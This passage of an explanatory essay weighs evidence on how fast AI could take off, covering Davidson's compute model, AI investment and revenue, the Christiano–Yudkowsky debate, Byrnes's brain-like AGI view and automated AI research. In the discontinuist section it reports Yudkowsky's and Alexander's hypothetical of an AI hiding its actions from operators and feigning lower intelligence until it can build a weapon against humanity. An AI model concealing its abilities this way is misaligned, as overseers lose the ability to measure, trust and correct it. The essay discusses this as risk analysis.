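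Davidson then adds the work that AI does during takeoff. If AI automates half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and total output at least doubles. Output can rise further if AI does much more of the automated work than people used to do, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. Automating a fraction *x* of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and, on his best guess about bottlenecks, by at most 1/(1 − *x*)³. The range is 2 to 8 for half of all tasks and 1.25 to about 2 for 20% of them.

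The same formula applies to research. At first, AI that automates half of R&D tasks at least doubles yearly progress in software and chips. The faster progress produces better AI, which automates more tasks. Automation also makes the world richer, so there is more money for training. Together, these effects shorten the twelve years to about five.

Finally, Davidson ran the model many times with different plausible values for its inputs. The table gives the results and his personal estimates, both published by Open Philanthropy. His estimates include possibilities the model leaves out, such as jumps in capability and delays in using new systems.

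| Chance that takeoff is shorter | Simulation | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

These are judgments from 2023, and Davidson said his own were still changing a lot. They also depend heavily on how hard AGI is to build. His central assumption was that training it with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations. When he lowered this to about 10³¹, his estimated chance of a takeoff shorter than a year rose from about 25% to about 40%.

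Davidson assumes in his model that AI's abilities improve continuously with research effort, so the model can't show that progress will be smooth. Someone who expects a jump will reject that assumption. The model is more useful for showing how fast a takeoff could be even if progress is smooth.

Davidson also chose the growth of investment himself, basing it on earlier surges such as US defense and space research after the Second World War. He did not model how AI companies would reinvest their revenue. Epoch AI, whose staff had programmed his model, made investment endogenous in its own model, *GATE* (2025), which calculates how much people invest instead of taking the amount as given. *GATE* also includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly.

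Investment may rise well before AGI because it can respond to the gains that people expect from automation, but adjustment costs make a very sudden rise expensive. Both points matter to the gradualist argument. Users of *GATE* can vary its assumptions and compare the resulting scenarios. This helps show which assumptions a slow takeoff needs, but not whether they are true.

### How investment can make takeoff faster

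Investment makes it harder for one project to leap ahead of the others, but it doesn't stop them all from speeding up together. If every developer multiplied its research budget by five each year, the leader might never be more than a few months ahead, and the whole industry could still go from modest systems to AGI very quickly.

In Davidson's simulation, takeoffs shorter than a year come mostly from this kind of acceleration. The gap between 20% and 100% is small in these runs, and developers cross much of it just by using a larger share of the world's chips for their biggest training run. AI may also have automated much of AI research by then. Davidson put about a 15% chance on a takeoff of less than a year without any jump in capability.

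The effect of investment on takeoff speed therefore depends on its timing. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, having invested earlier does not change takeoff's top speed if investment has already reached its maximum when takeoff begins. If investment is still rising at that point, a further increase makes takeoff significantly faster. Gradualists therefore need much of the growth in spending to happen early, so that less of it remains to speed up takeoff.

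There is some evidence that the surge in AI investment has begun early, at much lower revenue than Davidson's model would imply. The model assumes that the surge begins when AI can automate 6% of cognitive tasks. By his rule of $500 billion for each 1%, that corresponds to about $3 trillion a year of added output. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is less than a twentieth of that, yet four technology companies already plan more than $700 billion of capital expenditure this year. Either today's AI can do far more than its revenue suggests, or investors have moved well ahead of what it can do.

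But the largest training run could still grow a great deal. Davidson caps spending on it at around 1% of world output, which is $1.2 trillion today and more than 130 times what Anthropic spent on all its computing in the first half of 2026. In 2023 he estimated that the largest run's share of the world's AI computing could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and that by 2030 the remaining factor would be only 10 to 100. Even a factor of 10 would allow about two years of unusually fast growth if the share tripled each year.

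Davidson also put about a 15% chance on AI becoming able to disempower humanity while it was still adding less than $3 trillion a year to output. This could happen if takeoff were too fast for companies to adopt the new systems, or if developers preferred to keep improving AI rather than sell it. He didn't give a higher probability because he expected AI to be capable of more than 60% of cognitive tasks before it became that dangerous, and $3 trillion corresponds to only about 6% of them.

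### Christiano's spending condition

In 2021 Christiano said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if R&D spending jumped from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year. Most of the research would then be so new that the industry would not have had time to use up the easy gains. Large surprises would be more likely, as they were when DeepMind took up Go.

The rise in data center spending isn't a good test of the gradualist case. Capital expenditure by the four largest spenders is growing by nearly 80% this year, but much of the equipment has uses other than AI research. A chip contributes to R&D only while researchers use it, and it may be used mostly to answer customers' questions.

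Actual spending on AI research is harder to find, but for the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, total costs give an upper limit. Judging by their revenue and losses, their combined costs were roughly $40 billion in the third quarter, or about $160 billion a year, including serving customers, marketing and all other expenses. Google, Meta and other developers also spend money on AI research, but it is difficult to separate from their other research spending. The industry's total could be several hundred billion dollars, but there is no sign of a jump to $1 trillion this year.

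Growth rates give a less reassuring comparison. If spending multiplies by *g* every year, each year's spending is *g* − 1 times everything spent before it. Christiano's condition, that one year's spending is ten times the earlier total, would therefore take elevenfold annual growth. Tom's Hardware finds that Anthropic's R&D spending rose about fivefold in a year. At that pace, Anthropic would spend about four times its earlier total each year. If spending grew by 80% a year, each year's spending would be only 0.8 times the earlier total.

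Anthropic probably grew faster than the industry as a whole, since it started well behind OpenAI in sales. Its growth may also continue for some time. By the same article's estimate, the five largest computing contracts in its prospectus would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $18 billion a year on computing. Much of the new capacity will serve customers, but if Anthropic kept its present split, about two-thirds would go to research and other internal work.

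So the industry hasn't met Christiano's condition, and would now find it hard to meet literally, because it has probably already spent well over $100 billion. But one leading developer has increased its research spending fast enough for the worry behind the condition to apply. A company that does most of its research within a single year has had little time to find out which improvements were easy.

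### When spending can no longer grow

Data center spending can't keep growing at its present rate for long. If the four companies kept increasing it by nearly 80% a year, they would spend about $4 trillion in 2029 and more than $7 trillion, or 6% of today's world output, in 2030. Their cash flow is already running short, so they would need to borrow heavily or earn far more from AI.

In Davidson's simple calculation, effective compute grows about two-and-a-half-fold a year instead of fivefold once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. If the industry still needed 1,000 times more effective compute at that point, reaching that level would take between seven and eight years without help from AI. This slowdown would support the gradualist case, since customers would have several years to adopt each improvement and the weaker systems would have longer to earn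 money.

One of the main uncertainties in the gradualist case is therefore whether spending peaks before or after AI approaches AGI. If AGI needs only one or two more rounds of rapid expansion, it could arrive while spending is rising fastest. If it needs much more expansion, investment growth will have to slow to roughly the growth rate of the sales that pay for it.

A developer that found a much more efficient training method could use it on a huge stock of existing chips without raising more money. Heavy investment makes it less likely that such a method is still undiscovered after years of searching, but it also increases what the discoverer could do with it.

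## The discontinuist case: revenue does not rule out a later jump

Discontinuists can accept that AI companies earn large sums from systems well short of AGI, but they doubt that this revenue is good evidence about what will happen when AGI arrives. Some expect a small change in design to cause a huge gain in ability. Others think AGI will be a different kind of system from the ones now on sale. A third view is that AGI will come from a project most investors have ignored. A fourth is that regulation limits what weaker AI can earn, however capable it is. A discontinuist need not accept all four, and the revenue of 2026 is harder to reconcile with some than with others.

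### Small changes with large effects

Yudkowsky rejects the gradualist assumption that an AI with nearly all the right parts will have nearly all the effect. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and got a tenth of its transactions. He also doesn't know of an earlier company that was built on 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

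His comparison between self-improving AI and a nuclear chain reaction shows how a smooth change in design could have an abrupt result. Suppose every improvement that an AI makes to itself leads to *k* further improvements of the same size. If *k* is below 1, one initial improvement eventually produces this total:

**1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)**

The total is 2 if *k* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, so when *k* is close to 1, a tiny change in design is enough to cause a large jump. Yudkowsky thinks humanity crossed thresholds of this kind when it invented writing and science, because each discovery then made further discoveries easier.

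The formula also supports the gradualist case. The total rises from 2 to 10 to 1,000 before *k* reaches 1, so a developer who approached the threshold slowly would first see AI become enormously more productive at research. The crossing would surprise people only if *k* covered most of that range in one step, or very quickly. Yudkowsky's main evidence that a single step can have such a large effect is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

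Chimps have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimps. Alexander notes that the increase from monkeys to chimps made little difference to the world, while the one from chimps to humans led to language, mathematics and nuclear bombs. OpenAI made GPT-3 about a hundred times larger than GPT-2. On the discontinuist view, most such increases bring ordinary progress but one brings AGI, and earlier revenue doesn't help predict which one.

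Yudkowsky puts more weight on the range of things the human brain can do. Natural selection shaped it for tasks like chipping flint hand axes and outwitting other humans, but people later used it to design nuclear power plants without evolving anything new for physics or metallurgy. Few genes separate humans from chimps, so he infers that a small addition to a chimp-like mind can open up a huge number of fields at once. AI developers might find an equivalent addition while their products were still doing much narrower work.

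Christiano answers that evolution wasn't trying to make chimps useful, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful. Alexander illustrates this with a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it sets one up, but only because it overlooked something obvious for years, which AI developers are less likely to do. Yudkowsky concedes that this should make AI's path look somewhat different from evolution's, but he doesn't accept that it makes a smooth path the default.

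The comparison shows that a small change to a mind can have very large effects. But it is one case, and evolution was selecting for something else, so it is weak evidence about how often researchers will find such changes when they look for them. Alexander also came to think it deserved little weight.

In 2021 Yudkowsky called the generality of GPT-3 "weirdly shallow", because it had learned many surface patterns without much depth. Customers now pay over $100 billion a year for its successors, so developers have found at least one way to gradually make AI more general and increase its revenue. The sales figures can't show whether this gradual progress will continue all the way to AGI or reach a threshold where capability jumps.

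Yudkowsky also describes a threshold at which even a slight improvement in an AI's ability to conceal its actions completely changes its behavior. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave, because they will probably catch it if it doesn't. That reason disappears once the AI is sure it can hide everything.

In Alexander's version, an AI with an IQ of 200 wants to destroy humanity and needs an IQ of 800 to build the weapon. If its IQ doubles every six months, its best plan is to wait a year and pretend to be less intelligent. During that year it would contribute less to the economy than it could, so revenue would understate its ability when an accurate measure mattered most.

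Weaker AIs would presumably try the same thing earlier and do it badly, which should give developers a chance to notice. Yudkowsky expects developers to misread the signs. An AI that has only partly worked out what its developers object to will avoid those things, and he thinks they will mistake this for good behavior. Revenue is little evidence of whether AI companies would make that mistake, which depends on how they test their AIs.

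### A different kind of system

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting text that people have written. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that LLMs are not an early form of AGI. If he is right, LLM sales are no better a guide to takeoff than sales of other useful software.

Byrnes expects an AGI to be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He doesn't think LLMs will ever manage this, however much developers train them or add extra software. He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance disagree and see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

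Byrnes expects AGI to come from a learning algorithm more like the one in the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome. People learned farming, science and rocketry without any change to that brain design. He infers from this that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet.

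Byrnes thinks a brain-like algorithm would look useless for most of its development. An LLM picks up human skills quickly by imitation but, in his view, struggles to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out almost from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Until it could use language and do intellectual work that LLMs can't, it would attract little attention or money. By then, he argues, it would also have overcome nearly every obstacle to superintelligence.

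His estimates are extreme, and he presents them as guesses:

- Going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence takes up to 30 person-years of research. The scenario *AI 2027*, which extrapolates from LLMs, has this step taking millions.
- It takes somewhere between no time at all and two years.
- Training a human-level system needs about a thousandth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4. One consumer graphics card might be enough.
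- The new kind of AI probably arrives in 5 to 25 years.

Because of these numbers, Byrnes expects no commercial warning. If a year of a researcher's time costs $1 million, 30 person-years cost $30 million, about 0.004% of what four technology companies plan to spend on data centers and other long-lived assets this year. A small group could raise that without a product. Any engineer who worked on selling the current version could instead be making a much better one, so he thinks the developers probably won't release anything before they have superintelligence.

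One gradualist reply is that if LLMs transform the world economy before AGI arrives, takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, even if AGI is an unrelated kind of system. Byrnes's view therefore requires LLMs to have a smaller effect than that. He expects them to become better, cheaper and so common that people take them for granted, as they do with cell phones, without world output doubling in four years. Revenue of $131 billion a year, or even $1 trillion, is easily compatible with this. Tens of trillions would be hard to reconcile with his picture of a world much like today's.

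Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives a more technical reply in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that even a completely new method would arrive first in a weaker and less efficient form. Developers could run it on the huge data centers built for LLMs, or combine it with LLMs to get something useful sooner. He expects someone to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

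Greenblatt also doubts that an idea will be quick to develop just because it is simple. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey much of how modern LLMs work, yet they took many years to build.

Even the AlphaZero family of programs supports Byrnes's case less than it seems to. In 25 hours of one training run, the Go program AlphaGo Zero improved from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. But Greenblatt warns that progress within one run can look misleadingly fast. He estimates that developers need 30 to 300 times as much computing power to reach a strongly superhuman level as to reach a skilled human level.

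Byrnes had tried to answer this kind of objection in advance. He argues that if progress through the human range is slow, some obstacle must be slowing it down. That obstacle must allow the system to become impressive but keep it from becoming superintelligent, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes can't think of anything that fits. Greenblatt suggests that the obstacle could be inefficiency, since the first capable version might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take time.

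This seems a good answer, partly because LLM revenue strengthens it. The revenue helps pay for the large clusters on which somebody could run an inefficient prototype years before it would fit on a gaming computer. But Byrnes expects that by the time AGI arrives, the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies. Even if LLMs play no part in creating AGI, their revenue could make its arrival more sudden.

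Byrnes has changed his wording since 2025 more than his forecast. In a note he added in July 2026, he calls it somewhat misleading to claim, as many do, that LLM algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude over many years. Where the claim is true, he attributes the improvement to LLMs' heavy reliance on data and computing power, and he wouldn't expect the same long series of improvements in brain-like AI.

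He also regrets saying that LLMs would plateau. He points out that chess engines still get better every year and aren't about to take over the world. He now expects LLMs to keep improving at some things while always lacking certain important abilities. Revenue is therefore a weaker test of his view, because sales could keep rising even if LLMs still lacked those abilities.

Other prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, also doubt that LLMs will lead to human-level AI. Their doubts support only part of Byrnes's argument, because a new method could still develop gradually.

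Much depends on how new the method has to be. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander treats AI methods as branches of an evolutionary tree. Today's chatbots have recent ancestors such as the transformer, the 2017 design behind LLMs, and distant ones such as the multi-layer neural networks of 1967. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning (networks with many layers).

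If the branch that leads to AGI splits off near the top of this tree, existing companies could add the new method to their products, as they did in 2024 when they trained models to reason step by step before answering. Customers would be paying for weak versions of it early on. Byrnes's scenario requires a split much further down, where companies' experience with LLMs is of little use.

### Breakthroughs away from the money

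Christiano expects heavy investment to use up the easy gains before AGI. Yudkowsky objects that money going into a large field doesn't reach every idea in it. The Wright brothers' work accounted for a negligible share of transport spending, and the first nuclear reactor was a small part of military research. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, many companies were investing billions in better software, but Yudkowsky knew of no other team of about 15 people with a large company's chips that was attempting anything like it.

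The industry could similarly spend a trillion dollars on AI while the decisive prototype remained outside the mainstream. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky describes someone spending $1 billion on the crucial approach before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a secret, something that people could find out but that hardly anyone believes is there. He says Christiano's forecast requires that AGI involve no such secrets.

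Christiano attributed AlphaGo's success to a large laboratory entering a small field, and even then he thought the jump was worth only a few years of ordinary progress. He also argued that a prototype able to improve itself explosively in a day would have had a predecessor, years earlier, that could do the same in a month, so the predecessor would have taken off first.

His account of AlphaGo has a weakness, which is that it depends on what counts as the field. DeepMind's work was a surprise in a thinly funded field if we count only Go programs, but software as a whole was very well funded. After any breakthrough, someone can define the field narrowly enough to make it look neglected. To rule out a surprise in AI, a gradualist has to show in advance that every promising approach is well funded. The spending totals don't show this because they don't separate LLMs from the alternatives, and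 a data center can run either.

Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of computing for research and other internal work in the first half of 2026. If it spent 1% of that on alternatives to LLMs, they would get about $59 million in six months, or nearly $120 million a year from one company. That is more than the $100 million in Yudkowsky's example, but split among a hundred ideas it comes to only $1.2 million each a year. The industry is now rich enough to fund many alternatives well, but a particular one could still be short of money.

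Money doesn't guarantee a discovery either. Byrnes notes that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex without finding its algorithm. He also compares the search for AGI to the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture with a $1 million prize, because a proof could be short and still take a very long time to find.

His examples of inventions that could have come much earlier include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. But he concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential, such as AI.

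Yudkowsky's examples are better evidence for a jump in capability than for a jump in impact. The Wright Flyer did something no earlier airplane had done, but airlines didn't carry many passengers until years later. In the meantime, competitors copied it and governments had time to react. To overwhelm the world quickly, an AI prototype would have to do something the Flyer couldn't, such as improve itself. So the argument about neglected projects shows how a surprise might begin, but it depends on one of the earlier arguments to explain why the surprise would be so large.

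He can imagine AGI first emerging from a lucrative area of AI with dozens of competitors rather than from a neglected project, although he thinks this fits the history of technology less well. Even then, he expects the results to be abrupt and fatal.

### Regulation and slow adoption

Yudkowsky doubts that weaker AI can do much for the economy, because growth in many industries is held back by the need for permission, which cleverness doesn't help to get. In 2021 he said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day but needed years to get it approved for sale. An AI that designed one in an hour would hardly help. He thinks regulation is also most of the cost of improving aircraft and medical technology, and that perfect translation software wouldn't let anyone move to another country. The only way he could see weaker AI doubling world output was by persuading voters to support open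 borders and more housing.

Regulation can delay the sale of AI products, but a dangerous AI does not need approval to act. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky has said seriously that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. The company responsible might already have the technology for such a car but still be a few years from regulatory approval. In this scenario, world output stays on its usual trend until the catastrophe.

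This argument weakens Christiano's claim that sudden $100 billion products should come before a sudden world-ending AI. By the end of the conversation, Christiano understood that Yudkowsky didn't expect such products, because bureaucracy would stop them from earning that much.

Christiano didn't believe the bottleneck was so general. He listed things AI could help people build in large numbers, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might refuse to allow it, but he thought it unlikely that all would. Yudkowsky answered that every developed country rejects open borders without needing to coordinate.

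Events since then have been mixed for Yudkowsky's argument. Regulation hasn't stopped AI companies from earning over $100 billion a year. But most of that money comes from code and chat, and Yudkowsky had already said that if he had to bet on a leap in income, he would bet on a lightly regulated product such as a coding assistant. His favorite exception was Bitcoin, which grew to a trillion dollars because regulators didn't stop it early enough. Today's revenue shows that such exceptions can be large, but it shows much less about whether AI can transform heavily regulated industries such as medicine or housing.

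The growth of data centers is harder for him to explain. Christiano had included computers and everything else in a data center among the things people could build. Four companies now plan to spend over $700 billion in a year on such equipment and other long-lived assets, so at least one kind of heavy construction has grown very quickly despite the rules.

How far AI revenue could rise without running into regulation depends on how much work is like programming. Christiano thought AI revenue could fairly easily reach a few hundred billion dollars a year just by capturing money that companies already spend on technology research. Much office work is also done on computers, often without a regulator having to approve each new tool. If AI can do that work, the limit could be several trillion dollars a year, which would greatly weaken the argument from regulation. If sales level off once most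 programmers are using AI, Yudkowsky's account of the economy will be much more plausible.

He also pointed out that when several companies sell similar coding assistants, competition can keep their earnings far below what the product is worth. Anyone who watches only sales could therefore miss progress, even where no regulator is involved.

### What Yudkowsky allowed and ruled out in 2021

Yudkowsky thought AI might earn a lot before AGI. When Christiano asked whether he would be surprised if AI were a pretty big deal in ten years without any AGI, he said he would be mildly surprised at most. He listed self-driving cars, a "super Codex" and AI companions among the things people might see by then. He imagined the companions as anime girlfriends running on GPT-6, and said they could be the subject of a moral panic and "a hundred-billion-dollar industry".

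The AI industry reached that size in about five years, mainly by selling to businesses and programmers. Companions were the wrong guess, but the improved Codex was a good one. Revenue of $131 billion a year doesn't contradict what he said.

Yudkowsky did rule out Christiano's picture of the years just before AGI, in which AI attracted trillions of dollars of investment and probably earned trillions as well. He said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The table compares parts of that picture with the situation in late 2026.

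| Christiano's picture in 2021 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI revenue is probably in the trillions. | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $131 billion a year. |
| Research and development on AI and its hardware costs something like trillions of dollars. | AI research may cost several hundred billion dollars a year. Four companies plan $720–740 billion of capital expenditure, much of it for other uses. |
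| Soaring valuations of AI companies pay for much of this research. | Investors value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and it had raised $141 billion before going public. |

Investment and valuations have moved a long way toward what Yudkowsky thought his model prohibited, but revenue is still well short of it. The four companies' capital expenditure for 2025 and 2026 totals more than $1.1 trillion. Christiano had expected investors to act largely in the hope of future profits, so investment running ahead of revenue fits his description fairly well.

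The prohibition was also less strict than it sounds. A few minutes later Yudkowsky said he could imagine AI earning a trillion dollars in some corner of the economy that regulators failed to control, as Bitcoin had, and setting off a trillion-dollar competition. His example was a chatbot that persuades hundreds of millions of people to give away much of their income, though he stressed that he did not mainly expect this. He was rejecting general improvement across the economy. A trillion dollars a year from coding tools would therefore strain his view, while the same amount from dozens of ordinary industries would contradict it.

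He said that 10% growth in world output in a year would be a clearer sign in Christiano's favor, provided the cause was clearly AI and not a recovery from something like a pandemic. He would agree that it looked like the beginning of what Christiano had forecast, but even that wouldn't strictly contradict his own model. LLM-like systems might spread into enough separate industries to produce such growth before anyone found the key to AGI.

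Yudkowsky asked whether anything observable before the end of the world would favor his view, but the discussion produced no agreed sign. He said the crucial technology might first do well on less popular tasks, rather than bring a big improvement on the tasks people already used AI for. It might also improve much faster on those less popular tasks as developers added computing power. Few customers would be paying for them at first, so the early signs would be more likely to appear in research results than in revenue.

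## Fast takeoff through automated AI research

On this third view, AI capabilities could take off faster than sales grow, even if AI improves smoothly and nobody invents a new kind of system. AI speeds up research inside the AI companies before it transforms the rest of the economy, and customers get only the versions that the companies choose to sell. Large revenue before AGI is compatible with this view, because a company could earn a lot from each generation of AI and still be only months away from far more capable systems.

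The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops that could cause one. In the software loop, AI improves the programs and training methods behind AI. The other two loops involve chip design and chip production, so they also need new factories. The software loop could be the fastest, because it can run on chips that companies already own.

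An early form of automated AI research already exists. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code and documents until 2023, then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots. Since 2025, AI agents have written and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files at a time.

### The research formula

Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let *A* be software efficiency, as in Davidson's model, and let *L* be research effort. The yearly gain in *A* is then proportional to:

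**L^λ × A^(1 − β)**

The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. Doubling the effort doubles progress if λ is 1 and multiplies it by about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and research effort stays the same, the growth rate of *A* halves by the time *A* has quadrupled.

While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it, and that doubling *A* lets the same chips do twice as much research. *L* then rises in proportion to *A*, which gives:

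**growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)**

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, stays steady if the two are equal, and slows down if β is greater, even though AI does all the research. Good was therefore wrong to treat the explosion as certain, because full automation starts it only if the extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have had to keep increasing their research effort to maintain steady growth, so ideas get harder to find. In a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson write that past software progress wouldn't have accelerated by itself either. They examine whether AI that does research could add enough feedback to make it accelerate.

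The value of λ − β greatly affects how quickly software efficiency doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If λ − β is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on), and all of them together take 24 months. If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before, and the total is about 93 months.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
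|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 times | 24 months | 24 months |
| 0.2 | 0.87 times | 70 months | 93 months |
| 0 | the same | 120 months | no limit |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times | 242 months | no limit |

Ten doublings multiply software efficiency by about 1,000. No real technology can improve without limit in 24 months, so the last column only shows what the formula gives if nothing interrupts the growth. Still, the fastest case shows how a smooth process could surprise anyone who watches sales. The first three doublings take 21 months and the next seven take less than three months, so a company that reports earnings every quarter could multiply its software efficiency by more than 100 between reports.

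The 12-month starting point is just a round number. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, software efficiency triples every year, so it doubles in about 7.6 months. Starting from 7.6 months instead of 12 reduces the two totals from 24 and 93 months to about 15 and 59.

### Waiting for experiments

The formula assumes that AI researchers can do without extra chips. In practice, they test ideas by training models, and faster thinking doesn't make the chips run faster. Suppose a project takes 50 days of planning and coding and 50 days of running experiments. If AI does the planning and coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 days instead of 100. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't get it below 50 days without running fewer or smaller experiments.

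This bottleneck lowers the return to research done by AI. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, progress would normally accelerate. But if research effort depends equally on AI labor and on computing power for experiments, doubling the labor alone raises effort by a factor of only 1.4. If the company gets no more chips, the exponent on *A* then falls from 0.5 to zero, and progress stays at a constant rate, or slows down if research depends more on computing power than on labor.

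AI companies use a lot of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Nobody knows how far AI labor could substitute for this computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labor and computing, but their results were inconclusive. More efficient software would let the same chips run more experiments, though this helps less if the important experiments require models nearly as large as the latest ones.

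New training methods may also need bigger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) became about 2.5 times more efficient per year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If that pattern holds, even a very good method that AI discovers might not be much use until its developer buys more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest the pattern arose because researchers expected computing power to keep growing, so they had little reason to look for methods that don't need more of it. AI researchers who were short of chips might look for such methods.

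The loop could also start and then stall. AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of training than others, and some parts have little room to improve. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that may quickly pick the apples on the low branches but leave the rest for people to pick.

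METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder describes the results in *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, though it considers this figure very uncertain. It then gave six AI models a version that people had already improved many times and a budget of up to $10,000, but the models made only small contributions.

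This was a hard test, since people had already made the obvious improvements. But AI companies have also employed large research teams for years, so AI that does research there faces the same difficulty.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They multiply three quantities:

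1. How much software progress a given increase in research effort produces. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
2. How much one extra ECI point increases research effort, which nobody has measured well.
3. How strongly software efficiency raises the ECI score. They estimate this at about 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

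The loop can sustain an acceleration by itself if the product of the two quantities is greater than 1. The first is 6.5, so the second, which is unknown, must exceed 1/6.5. Each ECI point therefore has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so under this model of the loop, Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer version made its research 15% more productive.

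Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual effect is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point.

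The threshold is very uncertain too. Another estimate in the same paper is that software efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% estimate is already above it. But research effort may be growing much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean each unit of effort achieves less, which would raise the threshold again.

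METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), with contributions from two of the paper's authors, describes the paper's calibration as very loose and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the effect of each ECI point has probably been rising. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, and even weaker evidence about 2027.

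Observers might not notice at first if it did. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model with a "reproduction number" that works much like Yudkowsky's *k* but also accounts for research getting harder. In this model, the number can cross the threshold of 1 before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can also be rapid without the number crossing it.

Forecasts from before and after the rise of coding agents differ, but they concern different events. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Even if an AI could do that, AI might not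 improve any faster than it would with human researchers.

### AI's share of research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Most direct evidence comes from AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which could distort the result if Claude misjudges its own contribution.

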